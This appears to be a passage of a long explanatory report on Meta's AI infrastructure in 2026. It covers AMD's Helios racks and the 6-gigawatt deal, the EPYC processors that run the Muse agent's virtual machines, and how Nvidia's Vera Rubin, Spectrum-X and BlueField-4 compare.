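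The chipmakers may have helped less directly, by making the offering more attractive to other investors. Meta disclosed the three large suppliers' interest on the morning of the launch, before other investors had to decide. Nobody outside the banks can tell how many orders came in for that reason.

The banks may also have favoured Nvidia and AMD when allocating shares. If the two companies got the full amounts they announced, and the orders did total $125 billion, the banks had $21 billion of shares left for other investors, who had asked for $121 billion and would have received about a sixth of that on average. This would not be unusual, since banks favour some buyers, often those they expect to keep the stock.

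According to MarketWatch, Meta's shares fell 1.9% on 26 October, which took roughly $30 billion off the company's value. Ralph Schackart, an analyst at the investment bank William Blair quoted in the article, thought the sale gave Meta much more flexibility in funding its plans, but he expected investors to remain wary that it might raise even more money.

Five weeks later the shares were trading slightly above the offering price. Javier Olivan, Meta's chief operating officer, filed notice of a sale of 1,466 Class A shares on 30 November at an average of $630.99, according to InsiderPost's *Olivan Javier filed a notice of share sale; launch of Muse Charm* (2026). The sale followed a preset schedule, so its timing doesn't indicate what Olivan thought of the price.

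At a share price of $630.99, buyers in the October offering had gained about 1%. If Nvidia and AMD had bought the amounts they announced and kept the shares, Nvidia would have gained about $29 million and AMD a little under $10 million. By fixing its price in October, Meta had given up slightly more than 1%, or about $340 million on 40 million shares, before any adjustment for interest. These amounts could change many times before Meta has to deliver the new shares.

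## What is the Helios rack, and how far has Meta got with it?

By early November 2026, Meta was testing its first Helios racks, which are AMD's 72-GPU cabinets. Neither company had said how many Meta had. The first gigawatt of the February agreement would take roughly 3,600 to 4,100 racks.

### The parts of the rack

ServeTheHome's *AMD Helios Architecture Deep Dive* describes a cabinet 1.2 metres wide, with 18 compute trays that slide in like drawers. Each holds one EPYC CPU and four GPUs. Six more trays hold the switches that connect the GPUs, and power shelves fill the remaining space.

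The standard GPU in Helios is the Instinct MI455X, which belongs to AMD's MI450 generation. According to StorageReview, AMD assembles it from eight pieces of silicon that do the calculations, four that move and store data, and twelve stacks of very fast memory called HBM4. AMD puts the memory next to the processor because moving data further takes more time and energy.

The EPYC CPU in each tray, called the host, starts jobs, prepares data and handles work that doesn't suit a GPU. ServeTheHome reports a 96-core version of the sixth-generation chip, Venice, while AMD's engineering blog gives a maximum of 256 cores per CPU. This difference explains why AMD's material lists about 4,600 CPU cores per rack, while a rack with 96-core chips would have 1,728.

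Three networks serve the rack. The fastest connects the 72 GPUs to one another, using a technology called Ultra Accelerator Link over Ethernet. Any GPU can reach any other through a single switch, and a program running on one GPU can directly read and write another's memory. This lets software treat the 72 GPUs as one machine. In older systems, GPUs could usually work this closely only within a server of eight.

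A second network connects the rack to other racks, using up to three Vulcano network cards per GPU. The cards come from Pensando, a company AMD bought in 2022. The third network connects the rack to storage and the rest of the data centre through another Pensando chip, Salina, which also secures the traffic. In its slides at the July launch of Helios, AMD (2026) also listed Broadcom's Thor Ultra among the networking parts, so Broadcom may earn money from some AMD racks.

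### Faults, power and cooling

Each rack has thousands of high-speed connections, and some will fail. According to AMD's blog, losing a single link reduces a GPU's bandwidth within the rack by about 3%, losing one of the 12 switches reduces it by 8%, and losing a switch tray reduces it by 17%. In each case, the data takes another route and the rack keeps working. Technicians can also remove one tray without draining the coolant or shutting down the others.

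Operators can divide a rack into isolated groups of trays, so that a broken GPU interrupts only the job in its own group. That job restarts from its last checkpoint, a saved copy of its progress. These features matter most in training, where one job may occupy thousands of GPUs and a single fault can make all of them wait. AMD's figures describe how the design should behave, and neither AMD nor its customers appear to have published failure rates from racks in daily use.

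AMD says the cooling system must remove up to 245 kilowatts of heat per rack, according to ServeTheHome. Nearly all the electricity that enters a rack turns into heat, so a rack needs up to about the same amount of power, roughly what 200 American homes use on average. Coolant flows through at 385 litres a minute, enough to carry away 245 kilowatts of heat while warming by about 9°C. AMD says the liquid captures roughly 89% of the heat and the rest escapes into the room.

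Many existing data centres can't supply this much power and liquid to one cabinet, so as well as receiving racks from AMD, Meta has to finish buildings with suitable electricity and pipework.

### ROCm

ROCm is the software that lets AI programs use AMD's GPUs. Developers usually write models in a framework such as PyTorch, which began at Meta, and ROCm turns the framework's operations into instructions for the chip. It also includes libraries for common calculations and for exchanging data between GPUs. Separate AMD programs manage the network inside the rack, monitor the rack's temperature and power, and connect it to the scheduling systems that assign jobs to machines.

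In AMD's tests on three models each for inference and training, software changes from one ROCm release to the next made inference 3.3 times as fast on average and training 2.4 times as fast. Customers may see smaller gains, since AMD chose the models, but the figures suggest that software updates alone can improve a new GPU's early results a good deal.

AMD's July slides also quote Jana van Greunen, an engineering director at Meta who works on PyTorch. She said that PyTorch's core tests ran successfully on the MI455X and that full support was "on track", which means support was not yet complete when AMD launched Helios.

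### Meta's rack standard

Meta helped design the cabinet. In October 2025 it introduced a specification called Open Rack Wide at the summit of the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares designs for data centre hardware. AMD (2025) announced the same day that it had built Helios to that specification. Open Rack Wide covers dimensions, power, cooling and servicing, and its racks are twice as wide as the previous kind.

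A shared standard can make it easier for Meta to use equipment from several manufacturers in the same building. According to The Next Web, AMD hopes it will also win customers among data centre operators that want to avoid depending on one supplier's connections. But a customer that replaced AMD's GPUs with another company's would still have to adapt its software, even if the new trays fitted the cabinet.

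AMD describes Helios as "a reference design, not a product for sale" in *Most Powerful Rack-scale AI Infrastructure*. Other manufacturers build the finished racks, and large customers can adapt the design. A visitor to the Open Compute summit, quoted by TechRadar, noticed that Meta's rack resembled AMD's but arranged power and networking very differently. The published specifications may therefore not match Meta's racks exactly.

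### What the figures mean

The figures in the table come from the launch slides and AMD's brochure for the rack. The speeds are theoretical maximums. A petaflop is a million billion calculations a second, and an exaflop is a thousand petaflops.

| | One GPU | Whole rack |
|---|---|---|
| Speed with 4-bit numbers | 40 petaflops | 2.9 exaflops |
| Speed with 8-bit numbers | 20 petaflops | 1.4 exaflops |
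| GPU memory | 432 gigabytes | 31 terabytes |
| Memory bandwidth | 23.3 terabytes a second | 1,670 terabytes a second |
| Links within the rack, both directions | 3.6 terabytes a second | 260 terabytes a second |
| Links to other racks, both directions | 0.6 terabytes a second | 43 terabytes a second |

**Computing speed** matters most in training, which takes roughly six calculations per parameter (one of the model's internal numbers) for each token, or piece of text. Training a model with one trillion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10²⁵ calculations. Running at a sustained 40% of its maximum 8-bit speed, one Helios rack would take 3.4 years. A hundred racks would take about 12 days, ignoring time lost exchanging data.

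The 4-bit speed is more relevant to running models than to training them. Numbers with fewer bits are less precise, but they take up less space and the GPU can process them faster. The lower precision often does less harm to a finished model than to one in training, because training depends on many tiny adjustments that can be lost to rounding.

**Memory capacity** limits how large a model the rack can run and how many people it can serve at once. At 4 bits per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up 500 gigabytes, which is slightly more than one GPU holds but less than 2% of the rack's memory. Much of the rest can hold the KV cache, the model's record of each conversation. Futurum's *AMD Helios Reaches Parity with Vera Rubin NVL72* notes that the space for this cache determines how many requests the rack can handle at once and how long they can be. Extra space is therefore useful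 for an agent like Muse.

Training a model takes more memory than running it, because the GPUs must also store the adjustments they are making. A common method uses about 16 bytes per parameter, so a trillion-parameter model would take up 16 terabytes, half of the rack's memory, not counting intermediate results.

**Memory bandwidth** is the speed at which the GPUs can read that memory, and it often limits how fast a model writes. The GPUs normally have to read all the parameters they are using to produce each new token. A Helios rack could read the 500-gigabyte model about 3,300 times a second, so a single user could receive at most about 3,300 tokens a second this way. Real speeds would be much lower, but each read of the parameters can serve many users at once. Computing speed is usually the limit when the model reads a user's request, because the GPUs can process all the request's tokens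 together.

**The links** determine how well the GPUs share a job. A GPU can exchange data six times as fast with GPUs in its own rack as with those in other racks, so engineers try to keep the parts of a model that communicate most in the same rack. Even the links inside the rack are much slower than a GPU's own memory.

In July, AMD reported that each GPU reached 20 petaflops with 4-bit numbers in its own tests, half the theoretical maximum. Memory reached 20 terabytes a second and the links within the rack reached 3.2, both closer to their maximums. Meta has not published results from its racks.

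Some articles give a lower memory bandwidth because AMD raised the figure during 2026. Tom's Hardware, reporting from the CES trade show, gave 1,400 terabytes a second for the rack. AMD's product page now lists both the new figure of 23.3 terabytes a second per GPU and the old one of 19.6.

### The 6-gigawatt agreement

AMD (2026) announced the 6-gigawatt agreement on 24 February and called it "definitive", which normally means a signed contract rather than a statement of intent. The companies also agreed to coordinate their plans for future chips, systems and software.

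The public terms are more detailed for the first gigawatt than for the other five. Meta is to receive Helios racks with Venice CPUs and a custom GPU based on the MI450 architecture, and AMD scheduled the first shipments for the second half of 2026. The companies gave no date for completing that gigawatt. They also published no price, no minimum purchase and no schedule for the rest. AMD gave Meta a warrant for AMD shares that becomes more valuable to Meta as shipments grow, so Meta has a reason to keep buying.

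Neither AMD nor Meta has explained publicly how the custom GPU differs from the MI455X. AMD said only that it had optimized the chip for Meta's workloads. When Mark Zuckerberg announced the agreement, he spoke of deploying "efficient inference compute", so Meta may want a chip better suited to running models than to training them. Such a chip might have a different balance of memory and computing speed, or use less power, but this is a guess.

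台灣產經新聞網 says Meta's collaboration with AMD began with the MI300X, on which Meta's engineers learned to run AMD GPUs at very large scale, and continued with the MI350 series, which they also used for training. Meta was then an early design customer for the MI450, according to Dina, and its work with AMD will influence the MI500 series too.

At its July event, AMD scheduled the MI500 for 2027, in a rack called Helios 500, and the MI600 for 2028. The later gigawatts will probably use these newer chips. Meta therefore avoids committing to six gigawatts of a single chip that could be out of date before the last ones arrive. But it takes the risk of agreeing to buy some chips that AMD has not finished designing.

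### How many racks make a gigawatt?

Schneider Electric's *10.4 MW Greenfield / 6.2 MW Retrofit*, a design for data centres that house Helios, allows for up to 246 kilowatts per rack. This is close to AMD's cooling figure, so it is a reasonable basis for the conversion.

The result also depends on what the gigawatt includes. If it covers only the power entering the racks, it would run about 4,070 of them (1,000,000 kW ÷ 246 kW). If it covers the whole site, some of the power goes to cooling and electrical losses, leaving less for the racks. Fierce Network's *Schneider Electric, AMD unveil Helios AI blueprint* reports that Schneider's design could draw as little as 1.12 watts for each watt that reaches the computing equipment, compared with an industry average of about 1.5. AMD's February announcement did not specify which definition the companies use.

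| What the gigawatt covers | Power per rack | Racks | GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racks only | 246 kW | 4,070 | 293,000 |
| Whole site, efficient cooling (1.12) | 276 kW | 3,630 | 261,000 |
| Whole site, industry average (1.5) | 369 kW | 2,710 | 195,000 |

The first two rows are the most likely for a new site with liquid cooling. The true number could be somewhat lower, because a data centre also needs power for storage, separate CPU servers and the switches between racks. If these took a tenth of the power in the second row, there would be about 235,000 GPUs. But racks do not all draw their maximum power at once, so an operator may install a few more than the calculation allows. For most purposes, 250,000 GPUs per gigawatt is a good enough estimate.

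Placed side by side, 3,630 racks would stretch for more than four kilometres and fill most of one of Meta's gigawatt-scale clusters.

Multiplying by six gives about 1.5 million GPUs for the whole agreement, but this estimate is much less reliable because Meta's custom chip and later generations may need different amounts of power.

### Was Helios late?

Reports during 2026 gave two different timetables for Helios. The Next Web wrote that AMD would ship engineering samples in the second half of 2026 and begin mass production in the second quarter of 2027. ABI Research, a technology analysis firm, gave the same dates in very similar words, so the two may have relied on the same source. Fierce Network also expected Helios to ship in volume in 2027. Engineering samples are early test units. If AMD could supply only these in 2026, Meta could not have deployed much of its first gigawatt before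 mid-2027.

AMD maintained the earlier schedule. Its product page put volume deployments in the second half of 2026, and at the July launch it described Helios as "in production today". AMD (2026) said again in its second-quarter results presentation on 4 August that Helios deliveries would start to increase in the second half.

The strongest evidence for AMD's version came with its third-quarter results on 3 November. Lisa Su told analysts that AMD had begun shipping the MI455X "in volume" during the quarter (Kovar, 2026, *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand*). She named Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle among the customers that had brought their first Helios racks online. She expected deployments to rise substantially in the fourth quarter, when manufacturers including Dell, HPE and Lenovo would start shipping systems.

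This makes it hard to argue that AMD had only engineering samples to offer in 2026. But "volume" has no fixed meaning, and AMD gave no number of racks. A company can ship thousands of GPUs while its partners are still learning to assemble and test complete racks, so the reports of a slower schedule could be partly right about when large deliveries begin.

AMD's sales forecast gives a rough idea of the scale of Helios sales. *AMD, 데이터센터 매출 97%↑…리사 수 "내년 매출 80% 이상 성장* (박, 2026) reports that AMD expected revenue to rise from $13.4 billion in the third quarter to about $17 billion in the fourth. A TechRadar headline from the Open Compute summit put the value of a Helios rack at $3 million. If that price were right and Helios accounted for the whole $3.6 billion increase, AMD would be selling about 1,200 more racks than in the previous quarter, or 0.3 gigawatts across all its customers.

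The real number could be higher if Helios is replacing sales of older GPUs, or lower if much of the growth comes from CPUs. Still, the estimate suggests that AMD will deliver most of Meta's first gigawatt in 2027 or later.

### What Meta is running

The dated statements show Meta's progress more clearly than Su's phrase "now running at Meta". On 23 July, AMD announced in *AAI 2026* (2026) that Meta had begun testing its workloads on Helios racks to prepare for deployment at scale. Engineers from both companies were working on the tests together, and AMD did not say where the racks were.

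By 27 October, when Su used that phrase, Meta had the first systems at its facilities but was still testing them. EconoTimes' *AMD Says Meta Is Testing Helios Systems* (2026) noted that AMD had not given a date for the broader deployment it expected or a number of systems.

A week later Su was more positive, telling analysts that customers were "running their latest models and workloads on Helios" and that the first deployments were performing very well. EconoTimes' *AMD Projects Data Center Above 80% of Revenue in 2027* (2026) also reported that the first systems were running customer workloads. But Su was speaking about several customers together. On 4 November, 박, citing Reuters, still described Meta as testing its first systems.

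Engineers normally run a real model in such tests to see whether a rack gives correct answers, keeps its speed for days at a time and recovers when a part fails. They might also send it a small share of users' requests before relying on it. None of AMD's statements shows whether Meta had reached that stage, and Meta does not appear to have announced that Helios was serving Muse or any of its other products.

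It is also unclear which GPU these racks contain. Su mentioned Meta's racks while discussing shipments of the standard MI455X, and in AMD's October announcement Dina said that Meta "will deploy" the custom GPU. The first racks therefore probably have standard chips. If so, AMD only loosely met its promise to begin shipping in the second half of 2026, because the February agreement specified the custom GPU for the first gigawatt.

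The pace of deployment in 2027 will depend on buildings and electricity as well as chips. An analyst on the November call asked whether AMD's customers would have the land and financing for the roughly 3 gigawatts of deployments planned for that year. Su replied that AMD had planned the deployments with its customers and knew which data centres the GPUs would go to.

Meta will have to share those 3 gigawatts with OpenAI, which has an agreement with AMD for 6 gigawatts, and Anthropic, which has one for up to 2. Together with Meta's 6, these agreements come to as much as 14 gigawatts, which would take nearly five years to supply at the 2027 rate. AMD intends to exceed that rate, but Meta is unlikely to have all 6 gigawatts before the last years of the decade unless it gets an unusually large share.

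## Why does Meta run millions of EPYC processors?

Meta bought most of its EPYC processors for ordinary work. Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp have needed huge numbers of CPUs to deliver pages, store messages and fetch photos since long before Meta had an AI agent. Muse adds to the CPUs' work because an agent spends much of its time using other software.

### One request to Muse

Suppose a user asks Muse to find the cheapest direct flight to Lisbon and add it to a spreadsheet of travel costs. Meta gives each user a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software that shares a physical server with many others. XenoSpectrum's *MetaのAI「Muse」は一人1台のクラウドPCで動く* (2026) describes how Meta divides the work, based on Meta's technical documents and on users' inspections of their own machines. The request would go roughly like this:

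1. The phone sends the message to the user's virtual machine, which runs on a CPU. Software there collects what the model needs, such as the request and the earlier conversation.
2. The virtual machine sends this text to GPUs elsewhere. The model reads it and writes an instruction to open an airline's website.
3. A browser in a separate virtual environment opens the page. A CPU runs the page's scripts and extracts the flight details.
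4. The details go to the GPUs. The model reads them and writes a short program to compare the prices and update the spreadsheet.
5. The user's virtual machine runs the program on a CPU, inside a sealed compartment that keeps faulty or malicious code away from the user's passwords.
6. The result goes back to the GPUs, the model writes its answer, and the virtual machine passes it to the phone.

Several users who examined their Muse machines found two virtual CPUs, about 7.7 gigabytes of memory and no GPU. Roach (2026) identified the physical processor as a 128-core EPYC Turin in *Meta Muse runs agents on AMD EPYC Turin hosts with two cores*. According to 杨 (2026) in *AMD 宣布向 Meta 投资 10 亿美元深化 AI 基础设施合作*, AMD confirmed in October that EPYC processors run the dedicated computing environments behind Muse. Meta has not promised users a specific amount of computing power, so other machines may differ.

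### When the GPU has to wait

In steps 3 and 5, the model can't continue with the errand until the CPU has finished. The GPUs can serve other people in the meantime, but this user has to wait, and the model's record of the conversation may keep taking up GPU memory.

Faster GPUs don't reduce the time a task spends on CPUs. If a task takes six seconds on GPUs and four on CPUs, doubling the GPUs' speed cuts the total from ten seconds to seven. The CPUs' share of the time rises from 40% to 57%, so each further improvement in GPUs helps less.

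Raj, Kundu and colleagues (2025) measured this division of time in *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution*. They ran five kinds of agent on two computers and repeated each test five times. The first had a 64-core Intel CPU and an Nvidia RTX Pro 6000 GPU. The second had a 72-core Nvidia Grace CPU and a faster GPU, the H200. The percentages below are shares of the total time from request to answer.

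| Agent's task | Step measured | First computer | Second computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer questions from documents | Searching the documents | 81–83% | Up to 89% |
| Write software | Running commands and code | 25–38% | Up to 65% |
| Answer questions from the web | Summarising web pages | 48–55% | 40–45% |
| Study heavy molecules | Calculating their shapes | 85% | 88% |
| Solve maths problems | Everything except the model | About 12% | About 23% |

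The coding agent is the closest of these to step 5 of the flight request. Its CPU work took up to 65% of the time on the computer with the faster GPU. But the two computers also had different CPUs, so the GPU may not account for the whole difference. The maths agent sent its calculations to an online service, which left little for the local CPU to do.

These percentages are probably higher than Muse's would be on similar tasks. Raj and colleagues used models with at most 32 billion parameters, and a larger model would spend more time on the GPU. Their document search compared each question with every entry in a 115-gigabyte collection, while many commercial services use faster, approximate methods. Two of the five authors work at Intel, which sells server CPUs. Still, the range from 12% to 89% shows how much the CPU's importance depends on the task.

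The CPU can also limit how many people a system serves at once. In the same tests, document search became the bottleneck on both computers once the system was handling more than 16 or 32 requests together. When the software overlapped the CPU work for one group of requests with the GPU work for another, the typical request finished up to 1.7 times as fast. Meta could therefore reduce some of the delay without buying more processors.

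Too few CPU cores can cause much longer delays. *CPU Micro-Architectural Characteristic Sensitivity Study on CPU-Side Agentic Task Latency* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which going from two cores to eight made one question-answering task 13 times as fast. Four times as many cores would not normally give such a large gain. The most likely explanation is that most of the delay came from tasks queueing for the two cores, and that adding cores eliminated the queue.

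### How many processors does Muse need?

Nobody outside Meta can calculate exactly how many processors Muse needs from the size of its virtual machines. XenoSpectrum points out that users aren't all active at once, that several virtual CPUs can share one physical core, and that browsers run elsewhere. But a rough calculation is enough to compare Muse's needs with "millions" of processors.

The Turin chip that Roach identified has 128 cores, and each core can run two threads, or streams of instructions, at a time. If every virtual CPU had its own thread, one chip could run 128 users' machines. A million machines running at once would need about 7,800 chips, and machines for all of Muse's roughly 10 million users would need about 78,000. Even if browsers and other supporting software needed three times that number in additional chips, the total would be just over 300,000.

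The dates support this too. AMD already referred to "millions" of EPYC processors at Meta in February 2026, more than six months before Muse launched.

Muse could affect future purchases much more. If it had a billion users and one in twenty had a machine running at any moment, Meta would need 50 million machines. The newest EPYC chips can run twice as many threads as the 128-core Turin, so on the same assumptions Meta would need nearly 200,000 of them, plus more chips for the browsers.

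### From Milan to Verano

台灣產經新聞網 names Milan, Bergamo, Turin and Venice as the EPYC designs in AMD's work with Meta so far. Meta plans to use Verano next. The core counts below are the maximum for each design, and Meta may use versions with fewer cores.

| Design | Launch | Most cores | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milan | 2021 | 64 | Faster cores, with a larger shared cache for each group of eight |
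| Bergamo | 2023 | 128 | Smaller cores, so that more fit on a chip |
| Turin | 2024 | 192 | Faster cores, and more of them |
| Venice | 2026 | 256 | More cores and much faster memory |
| Verano | Planned for 2027 | 192 | Low-power memory and a fast link to AMD's next GPUs |

More cores help Meta run more users' virtual machines on each server. These machines work independently, so it is easy to spread them across the cores of a large chip. A Venice chip has as many cores as four Milan chips, so using one in place of four saves space and usually power, both of which Meta is short of.

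How long a single errand takes depends more on the speed of each core than on the number of cores. The program that compares flight prices may use only one core, however many the chip has. Much of the software that agents run is in Python, and ordinary Python normally lets only one thread of a program run Python code at a time, so Raj and colleagues had to start separate processes to spread such work across several cores. Meta therefore needs fast cores to keep each user's wait short and many cores to serve everyone.

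Venice has more than twice Turin's maximum memory bandwidth. In its white paper on Venice, AMD (2026) lists 16 memory channels, each running at up to 12,800 million transfers a second. At eight bytes per transfer, that comes to about 1.6 terabytes a second. Without the increase, the extra cores could spend much of their time waiting for data. Venice also supports PCIe Gen 6, a faster connection to GPUs, network cards and storage.

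Verano has fewer cores than Venice. Wedelek (2026), in *AMD prezentuje procesory EPYC Verano dla AI*, reports that it belongs to the same EPYC 9006 family and will connect directly to AMD's MI500 GPUs. It will also be the first EPYC processor with an interface for LPDDR memory, according to Martin (2026), in *6 Big Intel, AMD And Nvidia AI Data Center Announcements At OCP*. LPDDR is low-power memory developed for phones and laptops, and in a data centre any electricity it saves can run more processors. AMD says it designed Verano for work increasingly limited by power, which describes Meta's situation well.

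### What a lead customer does

AMD calls Meta "a lead customer" for Venice. 台灣產經新聞網 published AMD's July account of a conversation between Lisa Su and Santosh Janardhan, Meta's head of infrastructure. According to that account, Meta was testing Venice-based servers in its labs and preparing to deploy them at scale. AMD described the first results as encouraging but gave no figures.

Such tests usually involve running the customer's own software for weeks and checking speed, power use and errors. Meta can find problems before it installs a chip in thousands of servers. AMD gets feedback from one of the world's largest data centre operators, which may also help it sell the chip to others.

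Meta's influence begins before the tests. According to the July account, Meta and AMD agree on requirements and engineering decisions during development, rather than Meta choosing from finished parts. Meta expects Venice to offer customisation in areas it particularly cares about, though AMD did not name them. The two companies were still working on Verano in October, Dina reported, so Meta may have more chance to shape that chip.

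A lead customer doesn't necessarily get exclusive rights, a lower price or a guaranteed share of production, and AMD has announced none of these for Meta. AMD launched Venice publicly on 23 July, announcing it together with Helios (AMD, 2026), and other customers can buy Venice too.

### "Millions" is not a new order

Meta had already deployed millions of EPYC processors, over several generations, by the time of the October announcement, according to Lilly's article on it. The article's headline, "AMD Bets $1 Billion On Meta As Millions Of EPYC CPUs Fuel AI Growth", could easily lead a reader to think that Meta had ordered them in return for AMD's money.

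AMD described Meta as "deploying millions of AMD EPYC CPUs" in its announcement of 24 February and repeated the claim in July, so the figure wasn't new when Lilly called it one of the more interesting revelations. It therefore has no visible connection with the $1 billion share purchase.

$1 billion would also be an implausibly low price for two million processors. It works out to $500 each, while large server processors normally cost thousands of dollars. And AMD was the one promising to pay the money, in exchange for Meta shares.

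The number of chips is also a poor measure of Meta's computing power. Two million Milan chips would have at most 128 million cores, while two million Venice chips could have 512 million. AMD has not said how many chips of each generation Meta installed or how many older ones still run. A processor that Meta bought in 2021 and later retired would still count as "deployed".

### Future orders

Neither AMD nor Meta has published the number, value or delivery dates of Meta's future EPYC orders. The 6 gigawatts in the February agreement refer to GPUs. The shipment targets for the AMD shares promised to Meta also refer to GPUs, so buying more EPYC processors would not by itself bring Meta closer to receiving the shares.

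The GPU agreement allows an estimate of part of the CPU orders, because each Helios rack contains 18 EPYC processors. At roughly 3,600 to 4,100 racks per gigawatt, the first gigawatt would include about 65,000 to 73,000 EPYC processors. All 6 gigawatts would include around 400,000 if later racks had the same design and Meta took the full amount. Meta would need other CPUs for its apps and Muse's virtual machines, but no public figure is available for those.

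AMD expects agents to increase demand for server processors across the industry. Wedelek reports that AMD forecasts the market could reach $200 billion a year by 2030, about 50% more than existing forecasts. AMD also plans to ship a rack called Helion (not Helios) in 2027. Tom's Hardware's *AMD debuts Helion reference design for agentic AI servers* describes a rack with up to 32,768 Venice cores, equal to 128 of the largest chips, and mentions a version without GPUs. Meta does not appear to have announced an order for Helion.

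AMD will have to compete for this business. According to Martin, Intel showed racks with more than 46,000 CPU cores at the October summit where AMD presented Verano. Meta has also said it intends to use more of Nvidia's Vera CPUs.

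## What do Nvidia and Broadcom supply to Meta?

Nvidia sells Meta most of the kinds of chips an AI cluster needs, while Broadcom mainly helps Meta turn its own MTIA designs into working chips.

### Inside a Vera Rubin rack

Nvidia builds the Vera Rubin NVL72 rack from 36 modules, each with one Vera CPU and two Rubin GPUs. That is half as many GPUs per CPU as in AMD's Helios.

Within a module, the CPU and GPUs can exchange 1.8 terabytes of data a second. The CPU's memory holds up to 1.5 terabytes, more than twice as much as the two GPUs' memory, so the GPUs can store data there that they need less often. For an agent like Muse, this could include records of conversations awaiting the user's reply. The link between the CPU and GPUs is about a twentieth as fast as the GPUs' memory, so data in constant use has to stay in the GPUs' memory.

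Nvidia's NVLink 6 connects all 72 GPUs so that they "behave as a single accelerator", according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*. Helios applies the same idea with a different connection technology.

The table compares the specifications that NVIDIA listed in November 2026 with AMD's for Helios. All the speeds are theoretical maximums.

| | Vera Rubin rack | Helios rack |
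|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 72 | 72 |
| CPUs | 36 | 18 |
| Speed with 4-bit numbers | 2.5 exaflops | 2.9 exaflops |
| Speed with 8-bit numbers | 1.3 exaflops | 1.4 exaflops |
| GPU memory | 20.7 terabytes | 31 terabytes |
| Memory bandwidth | 1,400 terabytes a second | 1,670 terabytes a second |
| Links within the rack | 216 terabytes a second | 260 terabytes a second |
| Links to other racks | 32 terabytes a second | 43 terabytes a second |

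Nvidia also advertises 3.6 exaflops with 4-bit numbers for inference. That is a "sparse" figure, which normally assumes the chip can skip some calculations involving zeros. The 2.5 exaflops in the table is the "dense" figure, which counts every calculation and is probably the fairer comparison with AMD's.

Helios leads on every measure except the number of CPUs, and its biggest advantage is 50% more GPU memory. Some of the other gaps are recent. Wccftech reported earlier Nvidia figures of 1,580 terabytes a second for the rack's memory bandwidth and 260 for its internal links, so the two racks' links were once equal on paper. Nvidia has since lowered both figures, apparently without a public explanation, while AMD raised its memory figure during the year.

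Some of Meta's own Helios racks may not have the extra memory. *Meta to use custom AMD Instinct MI400 accelerators with 144GB of HBM4* (Shilov, 2026) says Meta will reportedly use a custom AMD GPU with a third of the standard memory for some work, mainly recommendation systems. A rack of 72 of these GPUs would have about 10 terabytes, half as much as Nvidia's. AMD and Meta have not confirmed this, but it would make sense for Meta not to pay for memory that a job doesn't need.

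### Computing per gigawatt

Meta is short of power, so computing per gigawatt may matter more to it than computing per rack. Nvidia says a 100-megawatt data centre can run 40,000 Rubin GPUs, or 400,000 per gigawatt. The estimate for Helios was about 250,000 GPUs per gigawatt.

| Per gigawatt | Vera Rubin | Helios |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 400,000 | 250,000 |
| Speed with 8-bit numbers | 7,000 exaflops | 5,000 exaflops |
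| GPU memory | 115,000 terabytes | 108,000 terabytes |

On these numbers, AMD loses its lead. But Nvidia's figure assumes a large site built to Nvidia's own design, while the Helios estimate assumes that every rack draws its maximum power. If Helios racks normally draw less, Meta could install more of them and close some of the gap. Only measurements of both racks running the same models would settle the question, and Meta has not published any.

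Nvidia projects that a Vera Rubin rack will produce up to ten times as many tokens per megawatt as a rack from its previous generation, Blackwell. The projection is for one open model, Kimi-K2-Thinking, with long inputs. Meta may see a different gain with Muse, but even half as much would help, since it wants to serve a billion people.

### Vera CPUs on their own

Nvidia also sells CPU-only racks of Vera chips, which can do the CPU part of an agent's work. Each Vera has 88 cores and can run 176 threads. If a Muse user's machine needs two threads, as in the earlier estimate, one Vera could run 88 such machines, and the largest Venice chip could run 256.

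Venice's higher core count doesn't make it nearly three times as good, because the speed of each core matters too, and a larger chip usually costs more and uses more power. Nvidia promotes Vera for its performance per watt and gives it the kind of low-power memory that AMD plans to support in Verano.

Vera and EPYC also use different instruction sets, the basic commands a processor understands. Vera uses Arm, which is common in phones, and EPYC uses x86, the usual type in servers. Meta therefore has to prepare and test a separate version of any program it wants to run on both.

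### Spectrum-X and BlueField-4

NVLink works inside the rack. To connect racks, Nvidia offers Spectrum-X, a version of Ethernet, the standard technology for linking computers. Deutscher explains that it includes chips called SuperNICs, which connect servers to the network, and switches, which direct the traffic. According to Hashrate Index, the newest switch, Spectrum-6, can carry 102.4 terabits a second, enough for 128 connections of 800 gigabits each.

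AI training strains a network because thousands of GPUs send data at the same moment and then wait for one another. Suppose 100 racks of 72 GPUs each are training a model and must exchange their adjustments after each step. If 99 racks finish in 10 milliseconds but congestion delays the last until 15, all 7,200 GPUs must wait 15 milliseconds. Nvidia says Spectrum-X checks for congestion more than a million times a second, so the network can respond before the congestion grows.

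BlueField-4 is a separate processor that handles networking, storage and security tasks so the CPU is free to run programs. It can also help move conversation records from GPU memory to cheaper storage and back. Meta has not said whether it will use that feature, but it could help agents that keep long histories.

Security rules may also be safer on BlueField-4 than on the CPU. A malicious program that took control of the CPU's operating system could switch off protections running there, but it might not be able to switch off those on a separate processor.

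### Nvidia's February and October agreements

Meta and Nvidia announced their long-term partnership on 17 February 2026. Verdict reported that it covered millions of Blackwell and Rubin processors, while SiliconANGLE's *Meta agrees to buy millions more AI chips from Nvidia* (2026) reported millions of Vera Rubin GPUs and a similar number of Grace CPUs, the generation before Vera. Verdict's account is more likely, because Nvidia was not yet shipping Vera Rubin in large numbers.

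Even if "millions" means only two million Rubin GPUs, they would need about 5 gigawatts at Nvidia's ratio. AMD's agreement for up to 6 gigawatts would cover roughly 1.5 million GPUs. At an assumed $25,000 each, two million Rubin GPUs would cost $50 billion, so SiliconANGLE's estimate that the deal was likely to be worth billions of dollars is probably much too low. But the companies published no minimum order, price or schedule, so outsiders can't tell how many GPUs Meta must buy.

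Meta (2026) said it had already adopted Spectrum-X across its infrastructure and was using Nvidia's Confidential Computing for AI features in WhatsApp. This technology protects data while a chip is processing it, so even the machine's operator should not be able to read people's messages.

The October announcement therefore added less new hardware than it might seem to. Meta already had Spectrum-X, so Nvidia was describing an expansion when it said that Meta "will" deploy it. Meta had planned Vera Rubin clusters since February and now "intends" to expand them. BlueField-4, however, was not in Meta's February announcement. The companies also agreed to work on making Muse's models faster and cheaper to run.

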